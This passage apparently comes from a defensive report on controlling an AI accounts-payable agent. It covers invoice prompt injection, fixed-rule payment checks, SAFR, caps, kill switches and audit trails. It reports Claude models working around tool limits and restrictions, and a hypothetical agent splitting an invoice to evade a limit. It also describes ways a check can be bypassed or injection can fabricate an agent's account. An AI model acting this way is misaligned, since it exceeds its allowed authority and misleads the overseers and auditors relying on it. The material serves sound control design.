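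*Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a draft technical specification with no official standing, includes a doctored invoice among its examples of how criminals now abuse payment systems. It usefully compares this with older email fraud. In both cases, a legitimate payer sends money to a new beneficiary through an authenticated channel, so the bank has little reason to object.

Gong and colleagues cite AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, as showing that untrusted content can hijack realistic tasks. According to Tallam, those tasks include banking as well as email and travel. Neither paper measured how often current models give in, and even a low rate would not settle the matter, because a criminal can keep sending invoices with different wording. If a model resisted 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is

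1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The manufacturer should put harmless test instructions in sample invoices and count how often its own agent acts on them. The result would indicate how often the outside check would have to stop the agent, but even a low count would not justify leaving the check out.

Some designs reduce the risk by fixing the agent's steps before it reads anything from outside. Tallam describes one called CaMeL, which works out the steps from the user's trusted request, so hidden text would have less chance of adding a step such as a bank-detail change. But the invoice still supplies values, including the amount and often an account number, so the payment program should take the account number from the vendor master, not the invoice.

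### Agents that work around a restriction

An agent may also get past a restriction without an outsider's help. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that the company's Claude models took during tests and everyday internal work. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

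Most of these cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the limit instead of stopping. The cases described in detail arose in ordinary work such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms. Careful prompts are still worth writing, because Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries would probably have prevented some of the cases.

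Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The report covers only one developer's models and gives examples rather than rates. None of its four categories concerns accounting. It is good evidence that an agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle, but it does not show how often an accounts payable agent would do so.

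For the manufacturer, the closest parallel is the link-shortening case, in which Claude found a form of request that the tool's limit did not catch. Suppose the payables agent is told to clear its queue by month-end, and the check refuses a $14,000 invoice because it exceeds the $10,000 limit. The agent might enter the invoice as two $7,000 postings. Because the agent can reword a request in many ways, the check has to examine what an action would do to the ledger. It should also alert a person when it repeatedly refuses requests to post the same invoice.

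### The model proposes, and fixed rules decide

Gong and colleagues base their single-use payment authorizations on a simple principle, that reaching a conclusion should not give software the power to act on it. Under their August 2026 design, a payment goes through four steps:

1. The agent fills in a structured proposal with the payee, amount, payment route and the mandate it is acting under. It may attach its reasons, but they carry no weight in the decision.
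2. A separate program applies fixed rules to the proposal, using current records.
3. That program issues the authorization, or refuses and gives a reason code.
4. The software that sends the money verifies the authorization before acting.

With the same proposal, rules and records, the program always reaches the same decision, which makes it much easier to test than a model.

The researchers compared three arrangements on 36 scripted attacks across treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. In the first, the agent could act directly. In the second, the software around the agent checked each action first, but nothing verified it again at the point of payment. The third used the separate program. The table shows how many attacks each arrangement let through.

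| Scripted attack | Attempts | No check | Check in the agent's own software | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount too high, wrong asset, expired mandate or missing approval | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Out-of-date policy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Recipient or payment route changed after the check | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second use of one authorization | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
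| Total | 36 | 36 | 20 | 0 |

The check in the agent's own software caught the simple violations, so such checks can look adequate in a demonstration. It failed when something changed between the check and the payment. The researchers note that results of zero or 100% are expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or missing, so the experiment helps decide where to put the check but does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

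The tests also included four scripted cases in which the payment went through but the service never arrived. The two weaker arrangements marked all four as complete, while the separate program kept them open for someone to resolve. This difference matters most for service invoices, which have no warehouse count to confirm delivery.

A permission can also become outdated. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) describes financial agents that use information that was correct until circumstances changed, or treat permission for an early step as permission for a later one. For example, a trading system might reserve money for an order and later treat the reservation as approval to send it. The paper's design, SAGE-Fin, issues a different kind of receipt for each kind of effect and rechecks the current state just before the effect occurs. At the manufacturer, an invoice that passed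 every rule on Monday would have to pass again on Wednesday if someone changed the supplier's account on Tuesday.

Tang and colleagues wrote 616 test cases, and their prototype gave the same yes-or-no answer as their reference design in all of them. This shows that the software does what its designers specified, but not that the specification is safe. A version that checks replies to customers, which is quite different from checking payments, has also run in production at a digital-asset platform whose name is confidential. A team independent of the developers reviewed it very favorably, but the platform allowed the researchers to publish only the general conclusion.

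Fixed rules enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. If a criminal's account is already marked as verified in the vendor master, the check will approve every payment to it, so the telephone call that confirms a new account is still necessary.

### Singapore's SAFR model

The most detailed public model of such a check for finance comes from Singapore. On July 3, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper with a group of banks and technology firms. They called it *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR. It places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Four components make up the checkpoint, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a law firm's summary:

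- **Agent identity** matches each proposed action to a registered agent before anything else happens.
- The **controls repository** is the institution's rulebook. It draws on company policies, regulations, product rules and the limits that users set.
- The **disposition engine** compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
- The **audit log** records every decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

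The components share a governance envelope, a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports it. The payables examples below are invented.

| Outcome | What happens to the action | Example in payables |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | It goes ahead | A clean match for $4,000 |
| Observe | It goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | A clean match from a supplier that has sent nothing for a year |
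| Escalate | A person decides | An invoice 4% above the order |
| Deny | It stops | Any attempt to edit a supplier's account number |

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that the engine weighs: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Boksic works for Treblle, which sells software for monitoring traffic between programs, and so has an interest in stressing how much monitoring SAFR needs. But a company does need to know what normal activity looks like before it can detect unusual actions, and the manufacturer's 500 selected pilot invoices are a poor guide to it.

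SAFR also distinguishes ordinary controls, such as exposure limits, from controls specific to AI, such as a judgment of whether the evidence is good enough. Boksic notes that the AI-specific controls often give a probability, not a definite answer. A company can safely use them as an added reason to block or escalate an action, but not to override a fixed rule that the action has failed.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. With native integration, developers build the agent to produce a governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. Native integration gives the check more information about the agent's reasons, but it relies on the agent to report them accurately. Boksic says the white paper warns that a sophisticated injection could produce a false but consistent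 account of what the agent did. A gateway checks the actual request. A gateway that looks up the order, receipt and supplier independently is probably safer for an agent that reads documents from strangers.

SAFR is an industry reference model. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and it does not predict future rules. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a commentary on the white paper, still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS came to shape how MAS supervises firms. Under separate MAS guidelines on AI, financial institutions remain accountable for AI that other companies supply, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. Neither SAFR nor the guidelines bind an ordinary manufacturer.

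SAFR's case studies show that large firms consider its design workable, but not that it prevents losses. The cases involve companies such as Ant, OCBC, Visa and Mastercard and cover corporate banking, wealth management and insurance, according to *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026). In the payment and treasury cases, agents can carry out routine transactions within preset limits, and Rajah & Tann Asia reports improved efficiency and less operational friction. Neither its summary nor the news reports give the number of payments, the error rate or the share of payments that the checks blocked.

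More useful evidence may come from the next phase. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that in November MAS announced a sandbox, or supervised trial, for agents in corporate treasury and payments. An agent could monitor a company's cash and upcoming bills, decide when to move money and carry out permitted transfers using tokenized deposits, which are bank deposits in digital form. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would apply its own controls to each instruction. MAS also plans a "know your agent" protocol, through which a bank would learn whom an agent represents and what authority it has. A check at the bank would be valuable to a company like the manufacturer because the company's staff and software could not switch it off.

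### Six rules for one payment

Under the narrower claim, the manufacturer's agent only proposes payments, and staff release them. The same proposals could go through a fixed check first, whether a person or a conventional program then sends the money. For example, the bearings invoice is for $4,000, and a $400 credit for the 20 bearings that never arrived leaves $3,600 to pay. That payment must pass all six rules before it is sent.

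| Rule | Where the check looks | Result for this payment | If the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee approved | Vendor master | Active supplier with a verified account | Deny |
| Match complete | Order, warehouse receipt, invoice and credit | 180 bearings at $20 is $3,600 | Escalate to a clerk |
| Amount within limit | $10,000 limit, which the agent cannot edit | $3,600 | Escalate to a manager |
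| No recent bank change | Change history of the vendor master | No change in the past 30 days | Hold until someone confirms the account by phone |
| Daily total within cap | Running total kept by the check | $61,200 so far, so $64,800 of $100,000 | Wait, or escalate if urgent |
| Not a duplicate | All paid and pending invoices | No earlier payment for this invoice | Deny |

The second column matters most, because each rule is an independent check only if the agent cannot change the record behind it.

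These rules would stop the criminal's invoice at several points. The agent has no right to edit the supplier's account, and the payment goes to the account in the vendor master regardless of the hidden text. If a clerk fell for the same letter and changed the account, the rule on recent changes would hold the payment. But the rules would pass an inflated invoice for consulting work if the manager who received the work had confirmed the hours without checking them.

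The duplicate rule should compare the supplier, order, amount and date as well as the invoice number, because a supplier may send the same bill as "1043" and "1043-A." Duplicates can also arise inside the company's own systems. King Yew C, responding as an individual to a Financial Stability Board consultation, points out that software normally retries when a connection fails. A payment can then go out twice even though every component worked as designed. Testing does not remove this risk, and monitoring detects the duplicate only after the money has moved.

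The remedy is to give each payment a permanent reference number before the first attempt and block the sending program from using the same number twice. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the bank received the instruction, the program should check the payment's status with the bank before trying again. Meanwhile, the $3,600 should keep counting toward the daily total.

### How much a daily cap limits the loss

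A cap limits the damage when every other rule has failed. With a cap of c dollars a day and d days before someone detects the problem, the largest possible loss is

L = c × d

With a daily cap of $100,000 and two days to detection, the manufacturer could lose $200,000 if every payment is wrong and it recovers nothing. Without a cap, it could lose all the cash and credit its bank makes available.

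The $200,000 figure depends on how the company sets up the cap.

| Arrangement | Worst loss in two days |
|---|---|
| $100,000 in any 24 hours | $200,000 |
| $100,000 per calendar day, with a fault from 6 p.m. Monday to 6 p.m. Wednesday | $300,000 |
| Five copies of the agent, each with its own $100,000 in any 24 hours | $1,000,000 |
| No cap, payments at the average of $112,000 an hour | About $5.4 million |
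| No cap, one payment run during the two days | About $9 million |

A daily cap that resets at midnight allows three days' worth of payments in 48 hours. Several copies of an agent can multiply the loss if each keeps its own total. Emilia Protocol (2026), in a draft technical specification, notes that a signed permission alone cannot enforce one budget across several copies. The copies have to share one total, and the check has to reserve each amount before the payment goes out. Otherwise, two copies could both see the same $5,000 remaining and both spend it.

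Faults can take longer to detect over a weekend. If a fault begins at 5 p.m. on Friday and staff take two working days to notice it, instant payments could continue until 5 p.m. on Tuesday, bringing the loss to $400,000 over four days. Setting the weekend cap to zero would reduce the loss to $200,000.

A daily cap can also make it reasonable for the manufacturer to automate a small group of payments, but not the whole payment run. A limit of $100,000 allows 25 average payments a day, while the company receives about 1,000 invoices each working day. To pay them all, the agent would need a cap of at least $4 million, and two days of errors could then cost $8 million. If the company is willing to lose no more than $50,000 and takes two days to detect errors, the cap can be only $25,000, or six average payments a day.

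A velocity limit restricts how many actions an agent may take in a given time, whatever their value. The manufacturer might let its agent post up to 60 invoices an hour, about twice the agent's average of 28. This would slow an agent stuck in a loop, such as the one that made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour, but it would not detect a single clever fraud. The company should set a higher month-end limit in advance so that nobody has to raise the usual one in a hurry.

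### Stopping the agent

The check is also the best place to stop the agent. In the manufacturer's hypothetical drill, the agent's token kept working for almost an hour after the login was disabled. If the accounting system accepts only actions that have passed the check, a supervisor can set the check to deny everything, and the agent's next posting will fail.

Actions that the check has already approved are harder to stop. Gong and colleagues say a company needs an explicit policy for such actions and for how quickly a withdrawal of authority takes effect, but their tests covered neither. Short-lived permissions also help, and the program that sends payments should check for an active stop order immediately before sending each one. The assessor can order a stop while a batch of test payments is in progress and count how many still go out.

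Some conditions should suspend the agent automatically. The manufacturer could have the check do this after three refusals for one invoice, after any attempt to edit a supplier record, or when the daily total reaches the cap before noon. The accounts payable manager should approve a restart only after someone has found the cause. If clerks can restart the agent themselves, they will be tempted to do so whenever their queue grows.

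A stop can apply to only some of an agent's actions. Tallam lists six ways to intervene besides allowing or denying an action: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Narrowing is particularly useful in payables, because the agent can continue to read and match invoices while posting is off. Staff may be quicker to use a stop that disrupts so little of their work. Modifying an action is riskier in finance. A check that changes a payment from $4,000 to $3,600 and then approves it has both prepared and approved the payment, so it should send the correction back as a new proposal instead.

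### How the check itself can fail

These checks are most likely to miss a series of actions that are each acceptable on their own. Tallam observes that ordinary authorization software decides each request separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Such software would approve both halves of the split $14,000 invoice. A criminal who knew about the $10,000 limit and the $100,000 cap could stay under both by requesting ten payments of $9,900, for a total of $99,000.

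To catch this, the check has to add up related payments. Comparing the total billed on each purchase order with the value of the goods received is better than setting a weekly limit for each supplier, which would block too many genuine payments. The bearing supplier alone had nine genuine invoices for $36,000 due on one day. The check should also total payments by bank account, because a criminal may have several supplier records that share one account.

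A check can also depend on what the agent has already done. In Tallam's example, an agent that reads confidential material loses its normal permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. The manufacturer could similarly require a clerk's approval for any invoice that the agent processes after opening a message from an unknown sender.

The agent may also be able to bypass the check. Accounting systems often accept entries through screens, file imports, direct database connections and links to older programs, and the check may cover only one of these. As Gong and colleagues write, "a component cannot reliably police authority it can also bypass." The company should try each route from the agent's server and, every day, compare the number of ledger entries under the agent's login with the number the check approved. If the ledger shows 940 entries and the check approved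 938, two entries took another route. This comparison misses entries the agent makes under someone else's login, which is another reason to keep other credentials out of its reach.

A check can also fail open, which means it allows actions when it cannot do its job. For example, if the vendor master is unavailable, a badly written program may receive no answer about recent changes to a vendor's bank details and treat this as no change. Tallam wants such systems to fail closed, as do Gong and colleagues, so that nothing proceeds without a definite yes. The assessor can test this by disconnecting each data source in turn and submitting a valid test invoice, which the check should refuse every time.

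Failing closed delays work, although for posting the delay usually does little harm. A four-hour outage would hold up about 112 invoices. An outage is more serious on the day of a payment run, when staff may be tempted to switch off the check to complete the run. Gong and colleagues recommend planning a manual route before any outage, with named approvers, required evidence and a later reconciliation. The manufacturer could use its current payment process as this route.

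Finally, the check will sometimes stop valid invoices. Each extra rule makes this more likely. If each of the six rules wrongly failed 1% of the time, independently of the others, the share of valid invoices stopped would be

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

At 20,000 invoices a month, that is about 1,170 false blocks. Clearing them at ten minutes each would take about 195 hours, on top of the time for genuine exceptions. Checking every invoice by hand would take 1,000 hours, but 195 extra hours is still enough to create pressure to loosen the rules. In the prototype by Gong and colleagues, the separate check accepted all eight valid cases, but eight cases are far too few to predict the rate of false blocks in a real payables department.

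The manufacturer should count false blocks separately for each rule and look for the cause before changing a limit. If most come from deliveries that the warehouse records a day late, for instance, rerunning the check the next morning would clear them without weakening the match.

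## Records an auditor can use to reconstruct a transaction

If a company stores the result of a check that allows or blocks a payment, that result becomes evidence about the payment. An auditor may not review the payment until a year later, when the clerk who handled it has left and the vendor has replaced the model. The audit record, the stored evidence of what happened and on whose authority, must then be complete enough for the auditor to reconstruct the payment without anyone's help.

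The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates auditors of US listed companies. Under its *Staff Guidance Evaluating the Reliability of External Information*, these auditors already need to understand how a company initiates, authorizes, processes, records and reports certain transactions. An agent adds steps to this process, but the auditor still has to be able to follow it.

### Two records of the same payment

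The table shows what an auditor should be able to find out about the manufacturer's $3,600 payment for the bearings that arrived. The pilot's setup would leave the thin record. The sufficient record depends on the agent having its own login and a separate program checking each payment.

| What the auditor asks | Thin record | Sufficient record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent propose? | "Service account posted invoice," $4,000 | Pay the bearing supplier $3,600 by ACH, for invoice 8816 less a $400 credit |
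| From which documents? | An invoice number | The invoice file as it arrived, the order for 200 bearings, the warehouse receipt for 180 and the credit note |
| Under whose authority? | AP-LINK | The agent's own login, acting for the accounts payable process under version 3 of the written claim |
| Which rules ran? | Nothing | All six payment rules, with their version, the figures each one read and the results |
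| Who approved it? | Nothing | The clerk who accepted the credit and the treasury employee who released the payment, by name and time |
| What did the company execute? | A posting, with no link to a payment | The ledger entry, bank reference, amount, account paid and matching line on the bank statement |
| Which model and configuration were in force? | Nothing | The model version, prompt version, list of tools and 2% match tolerance |

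The thin record is accurate but explains very little. The bank statement shows $3,600 leaving the account, and nothing accounts for the missing $400. Several programs shared AP-LINK, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent made the entry.

Gong and colleagues divide these records into those that show what a company knew before an action and those that show what happened afterward. The company needs a record of the decision to prove that someone authorized a payment, because the bank's receipt doesn't show this. It also needs later records to prove that the money arrived and the supplier delivered.

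The record should contain the values used in each rule check, because a link to the vendor master shows the vendor's current bank account rather than the one on file when the company paid. It should also include refused payments and the reason for each refusal. Otherwise, an auditor cannot tell whether every payment passed a rule or the rule never ran.

The model version helps an auditor find the transactions affected by a faulty update. In one of COSO's case examples, a legal team was extracting contract clauses when a vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse. The team returned to the old version within 24 hours. If a similar update caused the manufacturer's agent to misread invoices for three working days, an auditor could use the version field to narrow the search to about 3,000 invoices. For processes with a significant impact, COSO suggests keeping enough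 detail for an investigation, such as logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model settings and plugins.

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

An agent can attach a fluent explanation to every payment it proposes. For the bearings, it might write, "The supplier is well established, and the quantities agree with the receipt." A language model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not describe what led to the proposal. It can also be wrong, as it would be here if the agent had proposed paying the full $4,000. A criminal could also use hidden instructions to dictate both the payment and its explanation.

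The auditor wants to know why the company allowed the payment, which it did because the payment passed six rules and an employee released the money. Even a completely honest explanation from the model would cover only why the agent proposed the payment. Gong and colleagues therefore treat the model's reasons as useful for diagnosing problems and the fixed rules' decision as the official explanation of the authorization.

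An auditor can also test the rules' decision by repeating the calculation with the saved figures. The match rule multiplied 180 bearings by $20 and got $3,600. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* says that auditors need to know whether a tool relies on exact calculations or probabilistic predictions before they judge its output.

Gong and colleagues measured this in their 48 scripted cases by defining 13 fields that a full record should contain.

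| Arrangement | Fields present | Cases where the decision could be replayed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 38.5% | 0 of 48 |
| Check in the agent's own software | 53.8% | 0 of 48 |
| Separate check | 100% | 48 of 48 |

The comparison favors the separate check because the fields come from the researchers' own design and one of them is the result of the replay. The researchers also measured only whether each field was present, not whether its contents were true. Still, the comparison shows that ordinary logging, even with some checks in place, may not save enough information to repeat a decision.

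The record of which rules were applied does little to explain steps that required judgment, such as choosing an account code for an unusual invoice. The reasons the model gave may be the only explanation available for those steps, and a reviewer should check those reasons against the documents.

### Linking the agent's log to the ledger and the bank

The evidence for one payment is usually spread across at least four places: the agent's log, the check's log, the accounting system and the bank portal. The simplest way to connect them is to give each proposal a reference number and record it at every later step. An auditor should be able to trace a payment between its line on the bank statement and the original invoice, starting from either one.

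Some links are harder to build. If the manufacturer pays nine invoices from the bearing supplier with a single $36,000 payment, the record has to connect that payment to all nine. If the bank's reference field is too short for the company's number, the company needs a table that matches its numbers to the bank's. The systems also have to record times in the same time zone, or an approval can appear to come hours after the payment it approved.

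AI built into the accounting system can create another gap in the records. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents US audit firms, warns that "invisible AI" in everyday business software may influence financial reporting and change what the evidence looks like. For example, if the accounting system's built-in AI changes a cost center after the agent posts an invoice, the agent's log will not show the change.

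### Detecting changes to a record

Anyone who can edit an audit record can hide a mistake or a fraud. A common way to detect edits uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from the contents of a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash. Software can also chain records together by including the previous record's hash in each new calculation:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is record number n, H is the hash function and hₙ is the resulting hash. If someone changes the amount in record 500, that record no longer matches its hash, and the mismatch carries through to every later record.

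An administrator who controls the whole log could still change record 500 and recalculate the hashes from that point on. To detect this, the manufacturer could send the latest hash every evening to an internal auditor, who stores it where the log's administrators cannot reach it. If someone then rewrote the log, its hash would no longer match the auditor's copy. Gong and colleagues describe using a blockchain to hold such hashes, which could help when several organizations need to verify the same record. For one company's invoices, the internal auditor's copy is probably enough.

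Hashes can also tie an approval to an exact payment. If the treasury employee approves $3,600 and the payment program tries to send $6,300, the hashes will differ and the program should reject the payment.

These measures do not guarantee accurate records, since hashing does not correct a false entry or reveal a payment that nobody recorded. The company should therefore number its records consecutively and compare them daily with the bank statement as well as the ledger. The agent should not write the official record of its own actions. The separate check can write it, as in Singapore's SAFR model, and the agent's login should not have permission to edit or delete it.

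### How long to keep records, and what to leave out

The manufacturer should keep each audit record at least as long as the ledger entry it explains. Tax and company law set minimum periods that vary by country, and the auditor or a contract may require longer ones. Software logs often aren't kept long enough, because many logging tools delete entries after a few weeks or months by default. An auditor might not examine a January payment until the following February, 13 months later.

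The company cannot rely on rerunning the old model to fill gaps in its records, because vendors retire models and even the same version may give a different answer to the same input. If the vendor stores the logs, the contract should let the company export them in a readable form before the contract ends.

Keeping everything creates a privacy problem. COSO lists personal information hidden in source documents as a risk of reading them with AI. A sole trader's invoice may contain a home address and personal bank account, and a consultant's timesheet may name people who never dealt with the manufacturer. If the agent's log copies every email in full, this information ends up in a system engineers open whenever they fix a fault.

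A better arrangement is to store each document once in a restricted archive and put only its hash and location in the log. Engineers can see the last four digits of an account number, while the auditor can look up the rest. A plain hash of an account number offers little protection, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched. Passwords and access tokens should never appear in the log.

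If the law requires the company to delete a document, the company can keep the hash, which leaves the chain intact. The auditor can no longer use the document as evidence, so the record should state who deleted it, when and why.

### When a company relies on AI for a control

The amount of this evidence an auditor will expect depends partly on whether the company relies on the agent. Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on an agent if management uses the agent's output as evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works in practice. COSO gives two contrasting examples, which call for different levels of evidence.

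| | Reliance | No reliance |
|---|---|---|
| COSO's example | AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output | AI suggests matches, and a control owner repeats the match for all items or a sample and documents the review |
| Evidence | The same standard as for other financial reporting controls, including the prompt, configuration and model version, the reasons for choosing a sample, how staff resolved exceptions, and enough retained evidence to support the control's design and operation | Can be lower, in proportion |

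The same agent can fall into either category, depending on how people use its output. COSO does not specify how large a repeated sample should be, so the manufacturer's controller needs to agree on a size with the auditor.

COSO's definition of AI excludes rule-based automation, so a company that uses a separate, conventional program to match invoices relies on ordinary software for that check. But if the program uses an invoice total that the agent read from a scanned page, the company still relies on the agent for the total. It can avoid this by receiving invoices as structured data over a direct link with the supplier.

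KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes COSO's publication as guidance for applying COSO's 2013 framework, so it does not have the same status as the framework. KPMG calls AI reliance an "emerging topic" and notes that evidence such as confidence scores, dashboards and logs must itself be validated. When a company changes an AI system because of a problem, KPMG advises it to consider whether the problem was also a control deficiency. The manufacturer should therefore record why it changed a prompt as well as the new wording.

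### What US regulators have said

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies' financial reports, has so far applied existing principles to AI. In June 2025, Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant, said risk assessments and the ability to retrace an AI tool's steps would be key safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025).

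A year later, another deputy chief accountant, Michal Dusza, said AI was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance. Dusza expected the staff to issue reminders instead, according to Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. Dusza also asked whether managers know which AI their outside providers use and what assurance they get about it. The manufacturer should ask its vendor the same questions, since the vendor could change the model without changing the product's name.

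SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl published a statement on the responsible use of AI on December 3, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Like the OCC's framework for bank examiners, the statement calls AI "super intelligence." According to a more detailed account by the Chinese business outlet 观点新媒体, *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), management remains responsible for the financial statements and internal controls and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology vendor. Companies should review more of an AI system's work until they have enough evidence that it is reliable. They may later stop checking every output as it appears, but they may not remove human oversight, and Hohl regards overreliance on AI as a failure of human accountability.

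This position seems to allow an agent to post clean matches unattended, as long as the company first has evidence that the agent is reliable and continues to supervise it. It does not support a finance chief who blames the vendor for a misstatement.

The PCAOB has moved more slowly. Its changes to the rules on technology-assisted analysis do not specifically address AI (Federal Register, 2024). In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said the PCAOB had fallen behind and that audit firms needed guidance on validating and documenting AI (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). Dozens of comment letters later urged the board to put AI near the top of its agenda (Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

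For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company gives them electronically (PCAOB, 2025). The requirement is not about AI, but it applies to emailed supplier invoices that an agent processes. The manufacturer should therefore keep the original file, because the agent's summary cannot show whether anyone altered the invoice.

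The American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants, issued a practice aid for auditors in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid advises auditors to establish early how far a company relies on AI and to distinguish AI from standard automation. The manufacturer can expect its auditor to raise both points and would do better to have the answers before the agent goes live than at year-end.

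### Rebuilding 25 transactions

To test the records, the assessor draws 25 payments at random from the bank statement, because a sample from the agent's log would miss any payment not recorded there. Someone from outside the project team then tries to answer the seven questions in the first table for each payment, using only stored records. If that person has to ask a clerk what happened, the answer counts as a gap. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* similarly suggests that companies ask themselves whether they could reconstruct a random agent-executed transaction for an auditor.

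Asking seven questions about each of 25 payments calls for 175 answers. For the manufacturer's pilot, the bank portal shows what the company paid and who released each payment, which provides 50 answers. The other 125 are missing because AP-LINK's entries do not establish what the agent proposed, which documents it used, whose authority it had, which rules ran or which configuration was in force.

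Suppose the manufacturer builds the new arrangement and repeats the test, and the assessor finds seven gaps. Five payments involve credit notes that clerks left in their email, and two show the wrong prompt version because the log saved it only once a day. Both faults are easy to fix. The assessor should then draw 25 new payments, since the team could repair the records of the first 25 by hand. A gap in authority, approval or execution should block the move to production until a new sample is clean.

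Twenty-five clean files are good evidence that the records have no common fault. If a share p of all records had a gap, the chance of drawing 25 clean ones would be

(1 − p)²⁵

If 20% of records have gaps, the chance that the test finds none of them is about 0.4%. If 2% have gaps, the chance is about 60%, so the manufacturer could easily pass with 400 of its 20,000 monthly records incomplete.

A random draw can also miss unusual cases, so the assessor should add a few, such as a refused payment, a month-end correction and an invoice where a clerk overruled the agent. The assessor should count these separately because they were not chosen at random. The assessor should also ask an administrator to change one amount in a test copy of the log, then check whether anyone notices.

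A payment can be improper even when its records are complete and in order. If a criminal's account was already listed as verified in the vendor master, the auditor could reconstruct every step of a payment to the criminal. An approver's name in the records also does not show that the person looked at the invoice before approving it.

### The cost of keeping records that few people read

Most of the cost of full logging is the engineering work to connect the agent, the accounting system and the bank. Storage costs much less. If each record takes 50 kilobytes, 20,000 invoices a month produce about one gigabyte a month, or 84 gigabytes over seven years. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all of it would cost less than $2 a month, not counting the invoice files, which the company keeps anyway.

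Nobody will read 20,000 records a month, but software can check every one for missing fields on the day it is created. People need to read only a sample and the records of disputed payments. Rebuilding 25 transactions at 15 minutes each takes just over six hours, which is manageable every quarter. COSO describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork" and wants documentation in proportion to the risk.

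The answers to the seven questions should be kept as long as the ledger entry. The agent's full transcript, with every retry and intermediate reasoning step, is much larger, contains more personal information and is useful mainly for finding faults. If its auditor confirms that no control depends on transcripts as evidence, the manufacturer might keep them for 90 days, or longer if there is a dispute.

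## Whether human approval works as a control

An approver's name in the audit record shows only that someone clicked a button. Auditors had to look beyond sign-offs long before AI agents. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. It says auditors should consider how the reviewer found and investigated differences, what information they used, and whether they had the competence and authority to act. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) adds that asking management about the review is not enough.

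The manufacturer plans to have staff release every payment, because it may not be able to recover a wrong one. It makes two payment runs a week, each with about 2,300 invoices. A treasury employee who spends four hours approving a run has about six seconds for each invoice.

### When approval becomes a formality

Hsu and colleagues use reviewers' behavior to distinguish T2, where a person approves every material action, from T3, where the agent asks for help only when it needs it. A deployment counts as T2 only if its logs show that reviewers take time over approvals, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If reviewers approve proposals reflexively, the deployment counts as T3.

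A company can therefore move from T2 to T3 without anyone deciding to. It then depends on a person to step in when something goes wrong, but has never tested whether that person can. A vendor's tests cannot show whether the person can, and even an independent assessor needs the deployment's approval logs to find out. Hsu and colleagues suggest four indicators, which the warning signs and cautions below apply to payables.

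| Indicator | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Most approvals take a few seconds, however complicated the invoice | The clock may include hours when the invoice sat unopened |
| Edit rate | Reviewers almost never correct a proposal | An accurate agent needs few corrections |
| Rejection rate | Rejections fall steadily while the agent and invoices stay the same | The agent may have improved |
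| Account and amount on screen | The reviewer sees only "Approve invoice 8816" | A reviewer can ignore details that are on the screen |

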